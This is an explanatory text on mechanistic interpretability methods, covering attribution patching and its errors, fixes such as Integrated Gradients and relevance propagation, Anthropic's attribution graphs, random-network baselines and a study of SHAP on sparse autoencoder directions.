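Activation patching measures the effect of one internal component at a time, and each measurement takes another run of the model. This is manageable for the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, but not for single neurons in a large model. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion neuron-position pairs for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model. To avoid billions of runs, researchers studying network internals returned to gradients.

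### Gradient times input inside the network

Let *a* be a component's activation on one sentence and *a′* its activation on a second sentence. Let *M* be the output to explain, such as the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Activation patching replaces *a* with *a′* and measures

effect = *M*(*a′*) − *M*(*a*)

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed treating *M* as a straight line near *a*:

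effect ≈ (*a′* − *a*) · ∂*M*/∂*a*

This is gradient times input, except that an internal activation replaces the input and the second sentence replaces the baseline. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, call the version that scores connections between components "essentially identical" to gradient times input.

One forward pass on each sentence and one backward pass score all components at once. Nanda estimates that this is 30,000 times faster than patching every attention head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL. He recommends using it for exploration and checking the highest scores with activation patching. The most harmful error is then a low score for an important component, because nobody will check it.

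Attribution patching has a clear advantage over heatmaps because researchers can check its accuracy. It approximates the effect that activation patching measures, and they can compute that effect directly for some components to see how far off the approximation is. Heatmaps can't be checked this way because nobody knows the correct scores for the pixels of a photograph.

### A saturated attention head

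Kramár and colleagues found that attribution patching often misses components that determine where a head attends. Suppose a head splits its attention between "Mary" and one other word, and the output is 4 times the weight on "Mary". That weight is σ(*s*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)), where *s* measures how much better "Mary" matches the head's query than the other word does. If *s* is 6 on the original sentence and 0 on the second, the weight falls from 0.998 to 0.5. Replacing 6 with 0 changes the output by 4 × (0.5 − 0.998) = −1.99.

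At *s* = 6 the curve is almost flat, with a slope of about 0.01, so attribution patching estimates a change of −6 × 0.01 = −0.06. This is too small in magnitude because the curve has saturated, as it did in the one-input network earlier. Starting from the second sentence, where *s* = 0 and the slope is 1, gives an estimate of 6, which is three times too large.

The repairs also come from the older literature, and they do very differently on this example:

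| Method | Estimated change (true value −1.99) |
|---|---|
| Attribution patching | −0.06 |
| Integrated Gradients, five points between the two values | −1.99 |
| Exact attention weight, gradient for the rest | −1.99 |
| Gradient plus one second-order correction | −0.24 |
| The same correction in five steps | −1.95 |
| Relevance propagation with fixed attention weights | 0 |

Hanna and colleagues use Integrated Gradients. To save time, they blend the word vectors of the two sentences in five steps instead of moving each component separately, so five backward passes are enough to score every connection. As a result, the activations inside the network don't move in a straight line, and the scores only approximate the integral.

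Kramár and colleagues recompute the attention weight exactly and use the gradient only for what comes after it. They also address a second failure, in which a component's direct effect nearly cancels its effect through later layers. If these effects are 10 and −9, the total is 1, but a 10% error in the second can reduce the total to 0.1. To fix this, they block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the absolute values of the resulting scores.

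Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add the next term of the Taylor series, which accounts for how fast the slope changes. This single correction is not enough to fix the estimate in this example, but its size can indicate that the estimate may be unreliable. They divide the correction by the original estimate and treat a ratio above 0.3 as suspicious; here it is about 3. On one small model, this threshold flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were off by that much.

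*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation. Its rules treat attention weights as constants, so a component that acts only by changing those weights gets a score of zero.

### How large the errors are

Attribution patching finds important components better than it measures their effects. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), its scores for connections explained only 27% of the variation in the measured effects (R² = 0.27) and were about twice as large as those effects. Yet it recovers much of the circuits researchers had found by hand. For the sentences about Mary and John, Zhang and Wang found that it identified 95% of the 20 most important heads in GPT-2. One head it missed, which detects repeated names as the first step in the known circuit, ranked 7th by measured effect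 but 27th by attribution patching.

Zhang and Wang compared the repairs on the five components with the largest effects. The errors below are percentages of the range of measured effects:

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five-step correction | Integrated Gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Mary and John | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, Mary and John | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
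| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Mary and John | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not run |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | not run |

The corrections nearly solve the problem for some tasks and barely help with others. The errors on facts are puzzling because completeness guarantees that an exact integral for a single component equals its effect. Either ten integration steps are far too few, or the two calculations don't measure quite the same thing. By Zhang and Wang's own count, ten steps of Integrated Gradients need as many backward passes as the five-step correction, which they ran, yet they call Integrated Gradients infeasible for the largest models.

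Relevance propagation did better than the zero in the worked example would suggest. For the MLP layers of GPT-2 Large (the layers between attention steps), attribution patching had a correlation of 0.006 with the measured effects, while Rezaei Jafari and colleagues' method reached 0.956. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) offers a possible reason. It reports that replacing a model's whole internal state at one point still produced 90% of the effect when the attention weights were held fixed. Ignoring changes in attention may therefore cause little error for large components, though it would fail for the queries and keys that set the weights.

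These results may not hold for other models. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026), a study of robot-control models, attribution patching did not correlate significantly with activation patching in one model (*r* = 0.089). It predicted the largest positive effect for one kind of input change whose real effect was negative.

The causes are also uncertain. Nanda had suspected LayerNorm, a step that rescales activations, but *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) found that removing it from GPT-2 small made attribution patching no more accurate. EAP-GP, a newer fix for saturation, did worse than Hanna and colleagues' older one on both tasks in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026). In 2025, Sharkey and colleagues listed the errors of gradient-based attribution among the open problems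 in mechanistic interpretability, and the 2026 results have only partly solved this one.

Accurate scores for single components also don't guarantee a good circuit. To test a circuit, Hanna and colleagues keep its connections and replace all the others with values from the second sentence. If *b* and *b′* are the whole model's results on the two sentences and *m* is the circuit's result, they calculate

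faithfulness = (*m* − *b′*) / (*b* − *b′*)

If a model's two results are 3.5 and 0.5 and a circuit's result is 2.9, the circuit scores 0.8, because it recovers 2.4 of the 3.0 difference. This measure applies the insertion test to connections instead of pixels. On many of the six tasks, Integrated Gradients produced more faithful circuits than the plain gradient, even when both methods' circuits overlapped strongly with those found by direct intervention. Circuits based on the exact effects were sometimes more faithful than either.

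### Attribution graphs

Heads and neurons often do several unrelated jobs, so even a correct score for one can be hard to interpret. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) therefore scored units that are easier to label. They trained a "cross-layer transcoder", a relative of the sparse autoencoder that imitates a language model's MLP layers with a small number of active units. Each unit reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million units.

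When the team replaced the MLP layers of an 18-layer model with the transcoder, the resulting model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test included only prompts that the original completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the figure leaves out the easiest cases. To explain the output for a particular prompt, the team added correction terms for the transcoder's errors and fixed the attention weights and normalisation factors at their original values. This guarantees that the outputs match exactly, so the match is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

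An attribution graph connects the input tokens, the active units, the correction terms and the output logits. The score of a connection from unit *s* to unit *t* is

*A*(*s* → *t*) = *a*_s × *w*(*s* → *t*)

Here *a*_s is the activation of *s*, and *w* is the derivative of the input to *t* with respect to that activation. This is gradient times input again, but the approximation is now in the replacement model rather than the gradient. The scores are exact because only linear steps remain between two units when attention and normalisation are fixed, so a unit's incoming scores add up to its total input.

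For "36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku contains parallel routes, some estimating the size of the sum and another computing its last digit. The team tested this by setting groups of units to the negative of their normal values. Suppressing the units for numbers ending in 6 disrupted the last-digit route but left the size route mostly intact. The model answered 98 instead of 95, keeping the right tens digit but giving the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the units for numbers ending in 9 should give 92, but the model answered 91. A heatmap over the four digits could not have separated these routes or predicted either mistake.

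Ameisen and colleagues report that such experiments generally agree with their graphs, with some deviations. But the experiments, like the graphs, hold the attention weights fixed, so they can't reveal effects that the graphs miss for that reason. The graphs show what information moves between tokens but not why the model moves it. For example, when the model completes an acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group" with "DAG", the word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. The team suspects that the word acts mainly by changing where the model attends.

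They also acknowledge that the replacement model may use different mechanisms from the original. The correction terms have no incoming connections, so any path traced back to one ends there. Pruning typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and loses 20% of the behaviour explained, but the graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. Researchers then group and label the units by hand, which reintroduces some of the visual judgement that made heatmaps unreliable.

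*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) has since added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs. According to Neuronpedia, several groups have re-implemented the original method, and one of the resulting libraries supports open models such as Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B.

### Plausible findings from random networks

The randomisation test of 2018 showed that some heatmaps barely depended on what a network had learned. Internal methods can fail in a similar way. Heap and colleagues found in 2025 that sparse autoencoders can produce directions that look interpretable even for transformers with random weights, as Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues recount in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025). A random network's activations still depend on its input text, so a direction can respond to a recognisable group of words without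 taking part in any learned computation.

The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it did not correct for the large number of comparisons. Méloux and colleagues produced a similar result with a randomised BERT model and 300 sentences from film reviews. A probe, which is a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, predicted the reviews' sentiment better than chance.

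They propose comparing any finding with the same analysis of many random networks:

*p* = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (1 + number of random networks)

They tried this on three probing tasks, with 20 random networks for each. For sentiment, every layer of the trained BERT did better than guessing, but none differed significantly from the random networks. For parts of speech, only the middle layers differed significantly from the random networks. For the locations of places, the final layers of Pythia-160M clearly did better than the random versions.

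The comparison is sensible, but using only 20 random networks limits the test's statistical power. The smallest possible *p* is 1/21, or 0.048, and if a single random network scores as high as the trained one, *p* rises to 0.095. The sentiment result therefore doesn't establish that BERT learned nothing about sentiment. The new experiments also cover only probes, and the paper bases its warnings about autoencoders and circuits on earlier work.

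Méloux and colleagues themselves call passing this test "a very low bar". They are more concerned that several incompatible explanations can fit the same evidence. If either of two routes through a network is enough to produce an answer, a circuit containing only one route can pass a faithfulness test, whichever route it contains. They recommend reporting how uncertain an explanation is, as researchers do for clinical trial results.

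### SHAP on the directions of a sparse autoencoder

In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (October 2026), Xie and Al-Moubayed tested whether older attribution methods identify the directions that matter inside a language model. They took a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 directions from layer 7 of GPT-2 small and trained two probes, one linear and one a small neural network, to predict the sentiment of film-review sentences from its activations. They then used SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input to score how much each direction contributed to each probe's prediction.

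To measure real effects, the two researchers increased one direction at a time and recorded the change in GPT-2's logit for "wonderful" minus its logit for "awful". They did this for 116 directions. The table gives the rank correlations between scores and effects. "Size" ignores the signs, and "direction" takes them into account. Bold marks results that remained significant after correction for multiple tests:

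| Score | Linear probe: size | Linear probe: direction | Neural probe: size | Neural probe: direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | **0.26** | −0.05 | **0.28** | −0.16 |
| Integrated Gradients | **0.26** | −0.05 | **0.28** | −0.05 |
| Gradient times input | **0.26** | −0.05 | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| Probe's own weights | 0.10 | **0.41** | −0.01 | none |

For the linear probe, the three attribution methods are mathematically identical, so their scores count as one result. Those scores weakly indicated which directions mattered, and gave essentially no indication of whether a direction made the output more positive or more negative. For the neural probe, the methods' scores correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, much more strongly than with the measured effects. Agreement between methods is therefore as poor a guide to faithfulness here as it was for pixels and words.

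In a version of the planted-signal test, SHAP also detected added evidence much better than removed evidence. When the researchers added a clause such as "it was wonderful" to a neutral sentence, SHAP separated the directions that had changed from the others with an AUROC of 0.79, where 0.5 is chance. When they deleted a sentence's only sentiment word, the AUROC was 0.52.

The main result is weaker because SHAP explained the probes, while the interventions changed GPT-2. Even a perfectly faithful explanation of a probe could correlate poorly with effects on GPT-2 if the probe and GPT-2 use the directions differently, so the low correlations can't be blamed entirely on SHAP. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this design deliberately, because people want to understand the language model. They acknowledge that the study covers one model, one autoencoder, one layer and one task. When they repeated the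 analysis on ten random selections of 20 directions, no result remained statistically significant after correction for all the tests.

### What interventions add and what they leave open

An intervention can refute an explanation of a network's internals, as the addition experiments could have refuted the graph. But the result of patching depends on its direction. Nanda points out that copying an activation from a successful run into a failed one finds components that are sufficient, while the reverse finds components that are necessary. Both can fail when components are redundant. For the model that recognises dogs, removing one feature at a time misses the eyes, as occlusion did. Adding one feature at a time to an empty picture also fails, because all three features then score 0. A researcher would have to change two features together, and a language model has too many components to test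 every combination.

Patching also shows where information is without identifying the computation. In the sentences about Mary and John, Nanda's experiments showed information moving from the second "John" to the end of the sentence around layers 7 and 8. The heads there might pass on the name itself or the fact that it is repeated, and the result fits both. Distinguishing the two took further experiments on those heads. Even then, the explanation covers only the kind of sentence tested, and the same heads may do something else in other text.

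Some newer methods search for the most effective intervention by learning which part of an internal state to replace to change the answer. *Whose Effect Is It?* found that such replacements can act largely through the attention weights, although replacing the whole state acts mostly outside them. A learned intervention can therefore produce the expected answer by a route that the network hardly uses in its ordinary computation, much as an unrestricted search for image masks finds patterns that exploit a network's quirks.
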